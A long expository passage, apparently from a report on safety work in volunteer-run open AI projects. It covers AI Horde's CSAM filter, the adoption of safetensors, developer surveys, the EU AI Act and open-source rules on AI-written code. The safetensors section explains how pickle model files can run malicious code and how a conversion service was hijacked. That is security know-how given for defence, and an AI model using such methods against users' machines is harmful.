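5. **Safety check.** Software on the worker checks the picture for illegal content. If the picture fails, the software deletes it and substitutes a warning image.
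6. **Delivery.** The worker uploads the result, and the user retrieves it through the server.

Volunteers earn credits called kudos for their work. AI Horde's *Kudos* explains that harder jobs earn more, and that volunteers also receive a small amount for every ten minutes they are available. A standard image of 512 by 512 pixels earns 10 kudos. Someone whose computer makes 200 of these overnight earns 2,000 kudos, which she can spend on a similar amount of work by other people's computers, including work that uses models too large for her own. People with more kudos go ahead in the queue. The terms of service forbid buying or selling kudos, but users may give them away, and donors to the project receive some as thanks.

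Anyone can use the service without an account, though anonymous users start with no kudos and wait behind everyone else. Most completed requests come from anonymous users, who can be served because most volunteers never spend the kudos they earn. Anonymous access makes rules harder to enforce, since a person with no account has no kudos or reputation to lose. The project therefore has to check the content of requests and images.

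### What the coordinator and the volunteers control

The people who run the server control the accounts, the queue and the list of permitted image models. Volunteers need a special role for trusted users to offer an image model that isn't on the list. According to AI Horde's glossary, administrators appoint moderators and can change anyone's kudos, while moderators can restrict accounts and stop workers from receiving jobs. After attackers disrupted the text service, the founder limited how many workers a new volunteer could connect, according to *Epic AI Horde Documentation Update*.

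AI Horde treats volunteers as trusted once they have run a worker for at least a week and earned a significant amount of kudos. Volunteers whose workers misbehave collect suspicion points. Someone with too many points can no longer give or receive kudos, and the server may pause their worker. Moderators can clear the points if the person asks and has a good explanation. The face-swapping project could ban people from its chat, but they could still use the full program. Volunteers excluded from AI Horde also keep the software, but they lose access to the shared queue and the other volunteers' computers.

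Volunteers still choose which models to run and whether to accept requests for adult content, and they can stop at any time without giving a reason. They can also set their own lists of unwanted words. *NSFW filter is back!* explains that even volunteers who accept adult content can name concepts that should trigger censorship. Volunteers have no choice about the check for illegal content. This probably suits most of them, because their own computers make the pictures and few people would want to produce abuse images for a stranger.

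The coordinator has limited power. In *The Stable Horde*, a post about the image service, the founder admits that "we do not control the underlying workers" and warns users that a volunteer might see their prompts. The safety check on finished images also depends on these workers. The server can exclude a worker that produces bad results, but only after someone detects the problem. Other people can also use the published code to run a separate Horde with its own users, workers and rules.

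AI Horde's founder relies on persuasion where the server gives him less control. In *What About Paid Services on Top of the AI Horde?*, he writes that open systems cannot control how others use them, and asks businesses that use the service to contribute at least as much as they take. The leaders of the face-swapping project would have agreed that open systems lack this control, but the founder did not apply that view to requests his own server could refuse.

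### The filter against sexual images of children

AI Horde's founder, known online as db0, banned sexual images of children from the start. He explains in *AI-powered anti-CSAM filter for Stable Diffusion* that he chose to be cautious because it was unclear whether generating them for personal use was illegal. He ran the server, so he didn't need a consensus or a new licence to impose the ban. People kept trying to make such images, and he spent weeks of working time enforcing it.

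He first gave volunteers tools to block words and screened the text of each request before any worker received it. The text did not reliably predict what a model would generate, and he had to keep revising the screen. He then added a check of the finished picture to the worker software. This check uses CLIP, the kind of model LAION used to match pictures to captions, to estimate whether an image contains a child and whether it is sexual. The filter censors the image only if it detects both, and it also takes the wording of the request into account.

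Checking the picture is a better approach, because a picture can be abusive whatever words the user typed. Unlike LAION's clean-up, it also doesn't depend on lists of known abuse images, which wouldn't include a newly generated picture. AI Horde deletes suspicious images automatically, which can reduce the need for volunteers to look at them. Its documentation also lists human review as a control but does not explain who does it or when.

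### False positives and complaints

The founder reported "very few false positives" in his own tests. Most involved anime, in which adult women often look young. An earlier version had consistently censored naked pregnant women because CLIP associated them with infants, and he adjusted the filter to correct this. He did not say how many images he tested or what share the filter got wrong.

Because illegal requests are a small part of the total, most of the images a filter blocks can be harmless even if its error rate is low. As an invented example, suppose a service makes 100,000 images in a day and 50 of them are illegal. A filter that catches 90% of the illegal images and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others would stop 45 illegal images and about 500 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten blocked images would be harmless. A blocked image is therefore poor grounds for banning somebody. Replacing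 the image with a warning is a much smaller penalty, and most users can ask for another picture.

Some users have evidently been confused or annoyed. AI Horde's list of common questions includes why some images are just black with white text, and why the service censors images for people who have asked for adult content. The list doesn't show how many users complain or how often their complaints are justified.

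There is also no good evidence of how well the filter works. The founder hoped it would frustrate even the most determined abusers into leaving, but his post gives no figures for attempts or blocked images before and after the change. A useful test would have people with legal authority to view the missed images check a sample of what passed the filter. Without such a test, a fall in blocked images could mean that abusers had given up or that the filter was catching fewer of their images. It would be hard to know how many abusers had moved to their own computers, where AI Horde's rules do not apply. The filter can still deny abusers free computing power, which matters most for those who cannot afford a suitable machine.

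### Who maintains the service

Haidra, the organisation behind AI Horde, describes itself as volunteer-run and non-profit. For a long time, the service depended heavily on its founder. He wrote in *State of the AI Horde* (2023) that running and improving it was "basically a full-time job" and asked readers to support him with monthly payments. Many other people were lending computers to the service, which had nearly 100 image workers at the time. NLnet's *AI Horde* records a grant to the project from October 2023, with money from the European Commission, but does not give the amount.

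Filters need maintenance even if the rules stay the same. When AI Horde changed its worker software, it temporarily lost the filter that let volunteers avoid making adult images. The founder restored it with another developer's help. *Epic AI Horde Documentation Update* reports that by May 2023 the maintainers of the worker software had left, and the remaining developers had to put other work aside to deal with the problem.

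AI Horde has since published its image check as a separate software library, *horde-safety*, which other developers can build into their own services. The founder also made a related tool, *fedi-safety*, which lets people who run small social media servers scan uploaded images for CSAM. These operators have the same advantage as AI Horde, since the images are stored on machines they control.

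## The move to safetensors weight files

AI Horde can enforce its image filter because every request passes through its server. Hugging Face had a different problem. It wanted people to stop sharing models in a file format that can carry malicious software, but banning the format from its site would have cut off a large share of the models there. Instead, in September 2022, it published a safer format called safetensors, which its employee Nicolas Patry developed. The volunteers in this case are mainly the people who had to adopt safetensors, including hobbyists and researchers who publish models without pay.

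### How a model file can attack its user

Most developers build models with PyTorch, a free library for the programming language Python. PyTorch usually saves models with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. When someone opens the file, Python carries out the instructions, which can include calls to almost any function available on the computer. Pickle is convenient because a developer can save a model with all its custom parts in one step.

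It also means that opening a file can run a program. An attacker can publish a model that looks ordinary but includes an instruction to delete the user's documents or copy their passwords. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites discoveries of pickle models on Hugging Face that stole login details or gave an attacker remote control. Security specialists had publicised the danger since 2011, but according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, it was not common knowledge among people who work on machine learning.

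Hugging Face scans pickle files for suspicious instructions, but scanners make mistakes. When Kellas and colleagues tested two other scanners on 84 malicious models, one missed 9 and the other missed 40. Such scanners look for known dangerous operations, so they can miss attacks that use others.

### What a safetensors file contains

A safetensors file has three parts. The first 8 bytes give the length of the header. The header is readable text that lists every table of numbers in the model, with its name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file contains the numbers.

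Suppose a model consists of a single table with two rows and three columns. Each number takes 32 bits, or 4 bytes, so the six numbers take 24 bytes. Following the specification in docs.rs' *Crate safetensors*, the header could be:

```
{"table":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}
```

"F32" means 32-bit floating-point numbers. The positions are measured from the start of the data, and the second is the first byte after the table, so another table would begin at 24. This header is 61 bytes long, so the whole file is 8 + 61 + 24 = 93 bytes.

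A program that opens the file reads the header and copies the numbers without running any code from the file. It also checks that the header is consistent. For example, if the header gave the shape as two by four, the table would need 32 bytes, but the positions leave room for only 24, so the library would reject the file. The code on docs.rs also rejects headers larger than about 100 megabytes.

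The drawback is that a safetensors file cannot store custom Python objects or the code that defines the model's structure, so the user's software has to supply them.

### From release to default

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) found that the first person to adopt safetensors had also contributed to it. Within six days of the release, this person had added safetensors files to the pages of two well-known models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. They belonged to the organisations behind both pages.

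By November 2022, Hugging Face had a tool for converting existing PyTorch models to safetensors. Anyone could enter the address of a public model, including somebody else's, and the tool would send the owner a safetensors copy as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept, reject or ignore. The tool had to open pickle files, which exposed it to the attacks that safetensors was meant to prevent. In February 2024, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed how an attacker could hijack the conversion service this way.

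Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI commissioned the security company Trail of Bits to audit the safetensors library. Trail of Bits spent two weeks on the audit (*SafeTensors*, 2023), and Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues delivered the report, *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, in May 2023. They found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, but they did find unclear wording in the specification and missing checks that allowed someone to make a file valid in two formats at once. The developers fixed both problems. EleutherAI acknowledges that an audit cannot prove there are no flaws, but a format this simple leaves fewer places for them.

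Hugging Face then changed transformers, its widely used library for loading and running models, in two stages. Version 4.30.0 made safetensors a required component, so everyone who installed the library could open the new files. If a model came with both a safetensors file and a pickle file, the library loaded the safetensors file. In late 2023, the library began saving PyTorch models as safetensors by default, according to the release notes in *pypi transformers 4.35.0*. The developers had delayed this change until enough people could open the new files.

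Other projects followed. EleutherAI added safetensors support to its library for testing language models, and a developer proposed on GitHub that safetensors become the default for the remaining parts of sentence-transformers, a library for comparing texts. *CryptoTensors* (2025) reports that many leading open models are now distributed in the format and that the main programs for running them support it directly.

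### How owners responded to conversion requests

Casey and colleagues studied how existing projects reacted to safetensors. They started with nearly a million model repositories on Hugging Face in August 2024 and selected those that predated safetensors, had changed in 2024 and contained a model file. They could access 1,032 of these. They then examined 4,889 recorded changes to model files and identified each file's format from its contents.

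Only 418 of these changes added safetensors files, and 95.7% of those came from owners accepting a request from the conversion tool. Of the roughly 400 repositories the tool had converted, 98.7% still contained the old PyTorch file. Keeping both helps people with older software, but anyone whose program opens the old file gets no protection. The two files can also end up with different weights if the owner updates only one.

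Owners of older models in the sample who switched to safetensors rarely did the conversion themselves. The sample leaves out abandoned models and any published after September 2022, so it cannot show how common safetensors was overall.

Most owners did not respond to the tool. Casey and colleagues also collected 43,596 of its requests across the site and found that 83.5% were still open and only 13.9% had been accepted. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. It was 93% for requests made by Hugging Face staff, perhaps because they often converted models that they or their colleagues managed.

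The researchers suggest that other developers did not trust the tool or did not want to use it. That is probably true of some, but an open request is weak evidence of distrust, because a stranger may have made it and the owner may have stopped checking the page years ago. Fewer than 3% of requests were closed without being accepted, so outright rejection was rare.

Hugging Face left a model unchanged if its owner did not reply to the proposed conversion. Under lazy consensus, which treats silence as approval, the conversion would have gone ahead. That would have protected many more users, but it would also have put unchecked files on people's pages, and some conversions were faulty.

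### Why people switched without being compelled

Automatic conversion removed most of the work, but the owner still had to decide to switch. Then the transformers library made safetensors its default, so a volunteer who saved a model in the usual way produced a safetensors file even if she had never heard of pickle attacks. Casey and colleagues found that most of the changes made without the conversion tool came after November 2023, around the time the new default arrived. Their sample included only about 18 such changes, so the timing alone proves little. Pickle is much less common among models published later, which is stronger evidence of the default's effect.

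Faster loading gave people a reason to choose safetensors even if they did not care about security. EleutherAI says the files load around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor, although this figure comes from organisations that were promoting the format. Software can also load part of a safetensors model without reading the rest, which helps when a large model is split across several machines. In one discussion of a conversion request, a developer wrote that the point was "not so much in the 'precaution'" and that the files "are loaded much faster" into the program he used.

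Faster loading encourages adoption of safetensors because it benefits the people who publish models as well as those who download them. The format's security mainly protects strangers who download a model, since its publisher already knows that the file is safe.

Some developers switched because of security. Casey and colleagues read 418 posts and code changes that mentioned safetensors and found developers who contrasted it with the pickle format and worried about attacks. One expected the industry to move to safetensors for this reason. But the researchers chose posts by how closely they matched a search for safetensors and model saving, so developers who had never considered the issue were unlikely to appear.

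No study has measured how much each cause contributed. The evidence fits the view that the people who built safetensors and changed the defaults were motivated by security, while most others switched for convenience. Adopting the safer format also did not require volunteers to settle a dispute about values. People who share models disagree about pornography and about when an assistant should refuse a request, but hardly any of them want their users to download malware.

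### How many models still use pickle

Two later studies counted pickle files in repositories with at least roughly 1,000 downloads a month.

| Study | Repositories | Share with pickle files |
|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues | 16,661 of any age, in March 2025 | 44.9% |
| Qin and colleagues | 10,023 created between July 2025 and June 2026 | 9.3% |

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted only new repositories, so the fall does not measure how fast old models are disappearing. The studies also identified pickle files differently, with Kellas and colleagues relying on file names and Qin and colleagues checking further when Hugging Face had no valid scan result. Those further checks ruled out 580 of 10,125 suspected files, so this difference probably explains little of the gap. The most likely explanation is that most new popular models avoid pickle while older ones remain in use.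 In March 2025, 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickle files.

Neither study covers the many models with few downloads, which include most hobbyists' work. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,669,500 public model repositories on Hugging Face in February 2026. Pickle is not used mainly by amateurs. The most popular pickle model in the newer study came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month.

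Developers who hesitated over conversion mostly worried that it would damage their models. Casey and colleagues found 27 conversion requests with comments from at least two people. Some commenters reported that converted files crashed or would not load, or that models performed worse after conversion. In one case, the converted file behaved like the original model instead of the owner's refined version. The researchers suspect that the format itself may affect a model's weights. A fault in the conversion or loading software seems more likely, since the format only stores the numbers it is given.

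Kellas and colleagues add that developers are used to PyTorch's method and that pickle can store things safetensors cannot. They found that some people who adapted recent models, such as Llama 4 and Qwen 3, also published a pickle file containing their training settings. Changing the default format for weights did not affect these files.

PyTorch's developers have tried to make pickle itself safer. Since version 2.6, PyTorch by default opens a pickle file only if all the functions it uses are on a short approved list. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle models and found that 15.4% contained at least one model this setting would block. The maintainers of flair, a library for analysing text, turned the restriction off to keep their users' models working. Hugging Face avoided this reaction by changing how people saved new models while letting them open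 old ones.

### Who governs safetensors in 2026

Hugging Face controlled safetensors for the format's first three and a half years. On 8 April 2026, the company handed it to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. The Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and the code repository, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), and anyone can follow a documented path to becoming a maintainer.

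Hugging Face says that the project now formally belongs to the community, but two Hugging Face employees still lead the daily work and sit on the project's technical steering committee. The transfer matters mainly because the company can no longer decide alone what happens to a format that much of the field depends on. It may also help replace the remaining pickle files. The maintainers are working with the PyTorch team to use safetensors within PyTorch itself, which could reach developers who save their models without the transformers library.

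### What the format does not protect against

Safetensors makes the weight file safe to open, but some models come with separate code that runs when a user loads them. A user can therefore download safetensors weights and still run an attacker's program. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) reports that developers make little use of the available safeguards because they worry about compatibility. These safeguards include a setting in transformers that controls whether such code may run.

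The format also has no effect on what a model produces or how people use it. The LoRA files used to make deepfakes can be safetensors files too, so someone can open one without any risk to their own computer and use it to make pornography of a woman who never agreed to it. A scan of the file's structure cannot show whether a language model will give dangerous medical advice, because the harmful behaviour comes from the same kind of numbers as everything else the model does.

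## Barriers reported in interviews and surveys

Most owners who ignored a request to convert their model to safetensors left no explanation. Researchers can use interviews and surveys to ask developers what keeps them from adopting safer practices, but few have asked volunteers. The study that best covers volunteer-led AI projects, by Linåker and colleagues, was about collaboration.

### Why safety hardly came up

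Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects, only some of them volunteer-led. They asked how people collaborate at each stage of building and reusing a model, what motivates them, and how projects govern the work. One researcher coded each transcript, a second reviewed the codes, and the team sent its results to the interviewees to check. The findings included little about responsible practice or safety apart from copyright and data licensing. The researchers call this striking and recommend that others study it.

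The study's lack of a safety theme is weak evidence of neglect, because none of its three research questions concerned safety. The researchers also based their first list of codes on the interview guide, so a passing remark about safety was less likely to become a separate theme. A developer with half an hour to explain how her project shares data and computing may not mention how it tests for toxic answers. The study quotes EleutherAI's developer mainly on software libraries, governance and data licensing, although EleutherAI published *Deep Ignorance*, its study of filtering dangerous knowledge, in the same year. Some safety work also appears under other headings, such as the toxicity survey by Poland's SpeakLeash Foundation, which the study treats as an example of crowdsourced annotation.

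Developers' silence about safety testing is still informative. When asked about challenges, they mentioned copyright, computing costs and tedious data work. More of them would probably have mentioned safety testing if it had taken up much of their time. People also tend to present their projects favourably in interviews, so developers should have been inclined to bring up any safety work they were proud of.

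### Who answered questions about safety

Other researchers did ask about safety, but mostly asked people in companies. The AI Alliance, an association of companies, universities and non-profits, surveyed its members about the state of open-source safety in 2024. Spisak, Greco and colleagues report 100 participants in one place and 110 in another. About half the respondents came from enterprises, which made up only 19% of the membership, while independent developers and non-profits were the smallest groups. Meta and IBM led the Alliance's safety work.

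The survey is now mainly a record of what corporate developers wanted in 2024. They did not trust the existing safety benchmarks, and they most often asked for better evaluations. They cared about safety mostly for legal reasons, then because of regulation and customer satisfaction. A volunteer project may have no customers or legal department, so its members would need other reasons to care about safety.

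More than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists met in San Francisco in November 2024 for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, organised by Mozilla and Columbia University. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) lists three obstacles for developers who deploy open models: safety tools are not standardised, new uses and risks appear faster than the tools can adapt, and regulation may require technical controls. The paper credits the AI Alliance with identifying some of these, so the convening and the survey are not fully independent evidence. Its authors include people from EleutherAI and Hugging Face, but also from Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral.

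In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied developers who build software on models that others have trained. They interviewed 18 developers, then asked 86 others to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that particular problems made safety work difficult. Poor documentation and a shortage of people scored highest, at 4.26 each, and a lack of money and time scored 4.00.

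The order of the barriers is not very informative. Ten of the 11 scores lie between 4.00 and 4.26, a narrow range for 86 respondents, and only the conflict between safety and performance scored lower, at 3.72. Every statement also described a problem, so respondents who tend to agree with whatever they read would have raised all the scores. The study also represents volunteers poorly. Three of the 18 interviewees worked in open source, and the researchers excluded organisations labelled "community" when they recruited through Hugging Face.

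### Unpaid labour and turnover

Much safety work is data work, which developers avoid even when paid. A developer at the National Library of Norway told Linåker and colleagues that everybody wants to train a model but "nobody wants to do the data work". He said that even a fine-tuning set of 500 to 1,000 examples takes many hours. Checking a dataset for personal details is just as slow, and the person who does it has less to show for it than the one who trained the model.

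Projects may also end before they can establish a lasting practice. A developer at the Chinese company Ant Group said that many open-source AI projects disappear after one or two months. A group can filter a dataset in that time but cannot keep answering requests to delete personal data after it disbands.

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw the strongest conclusion from such problems. They argue that attacking a model to find its weaknesses, training it to behave well and monitoring it for new harms all need sustained investment that volunteer communities "cannot reliably provide". They cite no evidence for this claim. They also have an interest in it, because the paper argues for public funding and four of its eight authors are affiliated with the Public AI Network. However, another author belongs to LAION, which has faced such problems itself and took eight months to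 clean its image dataset.

Volunteers have done a lot of safety work, as SpeakLeash's toxicity survey and Open Assistant's message ratings show. But these tasks took minutes each, and Open Assistant still closed because it lacked people to run and moderate it. AI Horde, the volunteer image-generation service, is better evidence that volunteers can sustain safety work, because it has kept up a filter against illegal images even though some of its maintainers left. However, the founder did much of the work.

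Tan and colleagues are probably right about monitoring and other ongoing work. Their argument is weaker for work that is finished before release. They themselves point out that developers make critical safety decisions while selecting data and training the model. Volunteers can complete those tasks and then disband without undoing them.

The most direct remedy is to pay people, as BigCode did when it needed thousands of code samples labelled. A developer from Masakhane, the African language community, recommended asking contributors how they would like to be recognised or compensated, because some may value authorship or training more than a small fee. Masakhane teaches its contributors programming, experimental design and academic writing, and several of them went on to graduate study abroad. This training benefits contributors, but it may also lead the most capable ones to leave. No one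 has tested whether pay, credit or training does most to keep safety work going.

### Missing expertise and tools

The developers in Gao and colleagues' study who described a shortage of people partly meant a shortage of specialists. One said of his company that "you don't have any specialist for the AI safety". Another complained that there was no measure for deciding whether a model is safe enough. Without such a measure, a volunteer who wants to delay a release can rely only on her own judgement when a colleague disagrees.

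A project can get expert help if it asks for a limited amount. When Masakhane began work on evaluating machine translation, it asked for technical advice, and an American professor with many years in the field offered to help without having to join the project full-time. A volunteer project could similarly get a toxicologist's help for a few afternoons. This would work less well for monitoring, because nobody can predict when a new form of misuse will appear.

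François and colleagues found that developers of open models also have trouble with safety tools. A company that sells access to a closed model usually builds in a content filter, but someone who downloads an open-weight model has to find and install one. Several tools may do the same job but not work together. There are few safety benchmarks for languages other than English, or for models that handle images and sound.

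Many safety tools exist. Spisak and colleagues list Llama Guard, which checks a language model's inputs and outputs, and Garak, which tries many known ways of making a model misbehave. Both are free, so a volunteer mostly needs time to choose a tool, install it and judge its results.

Shared testing software reduces the work of testing models. A researcher who adds a test to EleutherAI's evaluation library can run it on every model the library supports without connecting each one herself. AI Singapore adapted a Stanford evaluation system for South-East Asian languages. Thai developers supplied exam questions, and Stanford researchers ran the tests to keep the results objective. These tests mostly measured ability, but in the same way a Thai volunteer could contribute questions about local scams or ethnic insults, which a translated American benchmark would miss.

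Poor documentation may be the easiest of these barriers to lower, since recording where data came from and what nobody tested requires no specialist knowledge of safety. Yet of the safety practices that Gao and colleagues asked developers about, only collecting users' feedback was less frequent than keeping clear documentation, which scored 2.93 on a four-point frequency scale. A template helps people remember what to write, but someone still has to update the documentation whenever the model changes.

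### Computing costs

An EleutherAI developer told Linåker and colleagues that most organisations lack the computing power to train a large language model. OpenGPT-X, a German consortium, used 800,000 hours of processor time to train its seven-billion-parameter model, Teuken, not counting the experiments. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $1.6 million.

This affects safety mainly through timing. Filtering the training data added less than 1% to the computing needed for EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* models, so the extra computing alone is a poor reason to skip it. But a group that discovers a problem after training may lack the resources to train again. A developer at the Allen Institute for AI said that his team has to agree on collaborations before it starts work, because collaborations change the experiments so much. A volunteer who proposes a filter halfway through a project is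 likely to be too late.

Hugging Face shared unfinished versions of its SmolLM model with start-ups and used their feedback before releasing the final version. The start-ups looked for abilities the model lacked. Outside safety testers could use the same arrangement to report faults while the developers still have computing time to correct them.

Public supercomputers are the best-established remedy for the cost. SpeakLeash trained on one in Poland, as BigScience had in France, and the computing centres benefited because large training runs test their machines. Tan and colleagues warn that Europe has spread its public computing across so many national language projects that none had enough to train a frontier model. Safety may depend more on whether a grant includes time for testing and correction. A project with a fixed slot and no reserve has to choose between finishing its model and checking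 it. BigScience dropped its tool for detecting names partly for lack of time.

### Legal exposure

Access to lawyers is very unequal. The National Library of Norway regularly consults its lawyers about what it may use and release. Because of pressure from copyright holders, its developers have considered releasing two versions of a model, one of them trained only on openly available material. Masakhane cannot afford extensive legal advice and relies on the customs of academics and its own community.

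A careful project may still inherit licensing errors from datasets it reuses. A developer at EleutherAI described "license laundering", in which people download, edit and re-upload a dataset until nobody can tell where it came from or who allowed its use. EleutherAI responded by listing sources whose licences it had checked, including YouTube channels run by universities, governments and non-profits. Other projects can reuse the list instead of repeating the checks. The list covers only licensing, and a properly licensed video can still contain private or dangerous information.

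A volunteer group without a lawyer has good reason to fear a lawsuit, and publishing a complete list of its training data sources makes the group easier to sue. Developers who respond by hiding their data can make safety worse. Tan and colleagues point out that outsiders who cannot see the training data cannot verify claims about a model's safety.

### What the EU AI Act asks of volunteers

The AI Alliance's respondents had the EU AI Act in mind more than any other regulation, wherever they lived. The Act applies to free models as well as paid ones. Under Article 53, anyone who provides a general-purpose model in the European Union must normally write technical documentation, give information to developers who build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

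Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if the licence allows people to access, use, modify and share the model, and if the weights and information about the model's design and use are public. They must still have the copyright policy and the data summary. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. It is less clear whether a RAIL licence, which forbids some uses, gives enough freedom to qualify.

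Many volunteer models are too small for these rules. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggests treating a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, images or video. A common estimate of the number of calculations is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For one of the *Deep Ignorance* models, that is 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion, or about 2.3 × 10²², less than a quarter of the threshold. A new model of BLOOM's size, trained on a dataset like ROOTS, would exceed the threshold.

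The Act defines a provider as a person, company, public authority or "other body" that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. An informal group could perhaps count as an "other body", but it has no legal existence apart from its members. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider of a model built by a collaboration is usually the coordinator, but it may be the collaboration itself, and each case needs its own assessment. For a project like BigScience, Hugging Face would be the obvious candidate. In a group with no sponsor, the person who runs the account and uploads the weights has the most reason to worry about being treated as the provider.

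Under the guidelines, people who adapt an existing model normally become providers of a new model only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. This exempts nearly all hobbyists, including those who remove a model's safeguards, since that takes very little computing.

For a small project that falls under the Act, the data summary is probably manageable if volunteers record their sources as they go, as BigScience's did. Reconstructing the sources after the volunteers have left would be much harder. A project could also ask a university or foundation to act as coordinator, so that regulators have someone to contact and no individual volunteer has to take on that role. The institution would probably want a say in the release in return.

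### Dependence on sponsors and hosts

The projects that Linåker and colleagues studied relied on others for money, computing and permission. Hugging Face had between 12 and 45 people working full-time on BigScience. A developer at Ant Group in mainland China could not apply for access to Meta's Llama models because his identity documents showed where he lived. Tan and colleagues add that Meta could stop publishing models or tighten its licence at any time, which would leave volunteers with old versions that nobody was obliged to fix.

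Far more of these projects depend on Hugging Face, which hosts most of their models and datasets. Nvidia, the AI chip company, confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face, as The Next Web reported in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*. It is unclear whether volunteer projects can still count on Hugging Face's services on the same terms.

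Those services include several safety practices that volunteers could not easily replace. Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malicious code, restricts some downloads to people who accept conditions, and removes copies of withdrawn files. Its staff also answer complaints about The Stack. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep the site open, since people who download models need hardware to run them. But that reason might not lead it to pay for moderation or keep staff working on opt-outs, so these services could get worse even if a promise of openness were kept.

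Volunteers who used Hugging Face already depended on a company with its own interests, and the purchase changes who controls it. They can copy their files fairly easily to another site, such as GitHub or China's ModelScope. Moving the links, discussions and access conditions that other people rely on is harder, and a second copy also makes the files harder to withdraw.

A neutral foundation can protect a single project from a change of owner. Hugging Face transferred safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation five months before Nvidia confirmed the purchase, and a Linux Foundation organisation hosts the RWKV language-model project. Neither arrangement provides alternative hosting for the millions of models on Hugging Face. Someone would have to pay for storage and moderators at a new host too.

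### Disagreement over values

The interviews contain little about disputes over what is safe or right. The EleutherAI developer came closest when he criticised BigScience, which he felt had been run by committee. He thought this took too much time and that a large group should seek compromise instead of agreement. This is one participant's impression, and it is easier to compromise on a model's size than on whether to publish it.

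Even developers who agree that a model should not cause offence may disagree about what is offensive. One of Gao and colleagues' interviewees rewrote test questions based on American culture to fit another culture's traditions. François and colleagues want safety tools that different communities can adapt, and they found that the people most affected by AI's harms have too few ways to influence these tools. Adaptable tools would let two groups use different filters on the same model, but they cannot settle a dispute over a shared dataset, where one group's decision to keep a picture affects everyone who appears in it.

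Volunteer software projects have recently had a similar dispute over AI-written contributions. Some members object on principle or worry about copyright, others find the tools useful, and all of them have to share the same code. Much of the argument took place in public, so it is easier to follow than most disputes within AI projects.

### Rules on AI-written contributions

LLVM, a collection of software for building compilers, developed its rules by repeatedly revising a public draft. Reid Kleckner, one of its developers, posted a proposal on the project's forum in 2025 and collected comments there and at meetings. An early version borrowed from the Fedora operating system's policy and made contributors responsible, in general terms, for their work. After the feedback, Kleckner replaced much of that version with a more specific duty and opened a new discussion because he thought the change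 was too large to include in the old one.

Under the policy that LLVM adopted in early 2026, contributors may use AI tools but must read everything the tools produce before asking anyone else to review it. They must also label contributions that are substantially machine-made and be able to answer questions about them. The policy bans software agents that act in the project's spaces without a person's approval, and it bans using AI on tasks reserved for teaching newcomers. Members did not have to agree on whether AI is good for programming, because the rules concern what one volunteer may ask of another.

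*To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) compares the published rules of 67 projects and communities as of February 2026 and sorts them by their main approach.

| Approach | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AI-written contributions out | 14 | QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, declines them because their copyright status is unclear |
| Accept them under special conditions | 40 | llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, allows AI only as an assistant and requires disclosure |
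| Apply the same standards to all work | 13 | curl, a tool for transferring data, has the same quality and licensing rules whether or not someone used AI |

The categories overlap. Of the 40 projects that accept AI-written work with conditions, 43% also ban some kinds of it, such as contributions written entirely by AI.

These numbers don't measure how common each approach is among software projects. Yang and colleagues began with the 800 most popular repositories on GitHub, removed those that were not software, and found explicit rules in only 37. They found the other 30 by following links from those 37. They studied what the rules require, but did not measure whether contributors obey them or whether maintainers save time. Some of the projects, such as PyTorch, also have many paid developers.

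Many of the rules are meant to limit the work of reviewing. An AI tool can write a thousand lines in minutes, but a person still has to check them. The maintainers of Oh My Zsh, a set of add-ons for the command line, wrote that "review is the bottleneck". Metasploit's maintainers, who work on a security-testing tool, described submissions that looked neat but did nothing they were supposed to do. After one member of Node.js's technical committee submitted 19,000 lines written with Claude Code, more than 80 developers signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions.

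This burden can leave less time for other checks because the same few people often handle both. Suppose two maintainers have ten hours a week between them, and rejecting a plausible but useless contribution takes half an hour. Rejecting twelve would take six hours, leaving four for everything else, including security problems and requests to remove personal data. At curl, the maintainers investigate security reports before other work, so invented reports take time from real ones. Nobody has measured this effect in volunteer AI projects, but their core teams are small enough for it to matter.

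The most useful rules for volunteer teams make contributors do more of the checking. Kornia, a computer vision library, requires contributors to include their own test results with any change to how the software works. PyTorch asks for an agreed issue before anyone submits a change, so reviewers don't have to work out the reason for the change. BigScience applied the same principle in its catalogue form's question about personal data. A dataset project could likewise reject any batch of text that arrives without a record of its origin, which would take only a few minutes.

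Stricter limits have greater drawbacks. The drawing-software project tldraw stopped accepting outside contributions until GitHub offered better ways to manage them. A project that depends on volunteers for its data and labels could not do this for long.

AI tools may also take over some of the reviewing. Tan and colleagues report that agents already sort incoming problems and do a first check of proposed changes. However, the best coding agents run on closed models and are usually sold by subscription, and the companies that sell them can record how developers work. A project that used one to screen contributions would have to trust its seller with any secrets or personal data in them.
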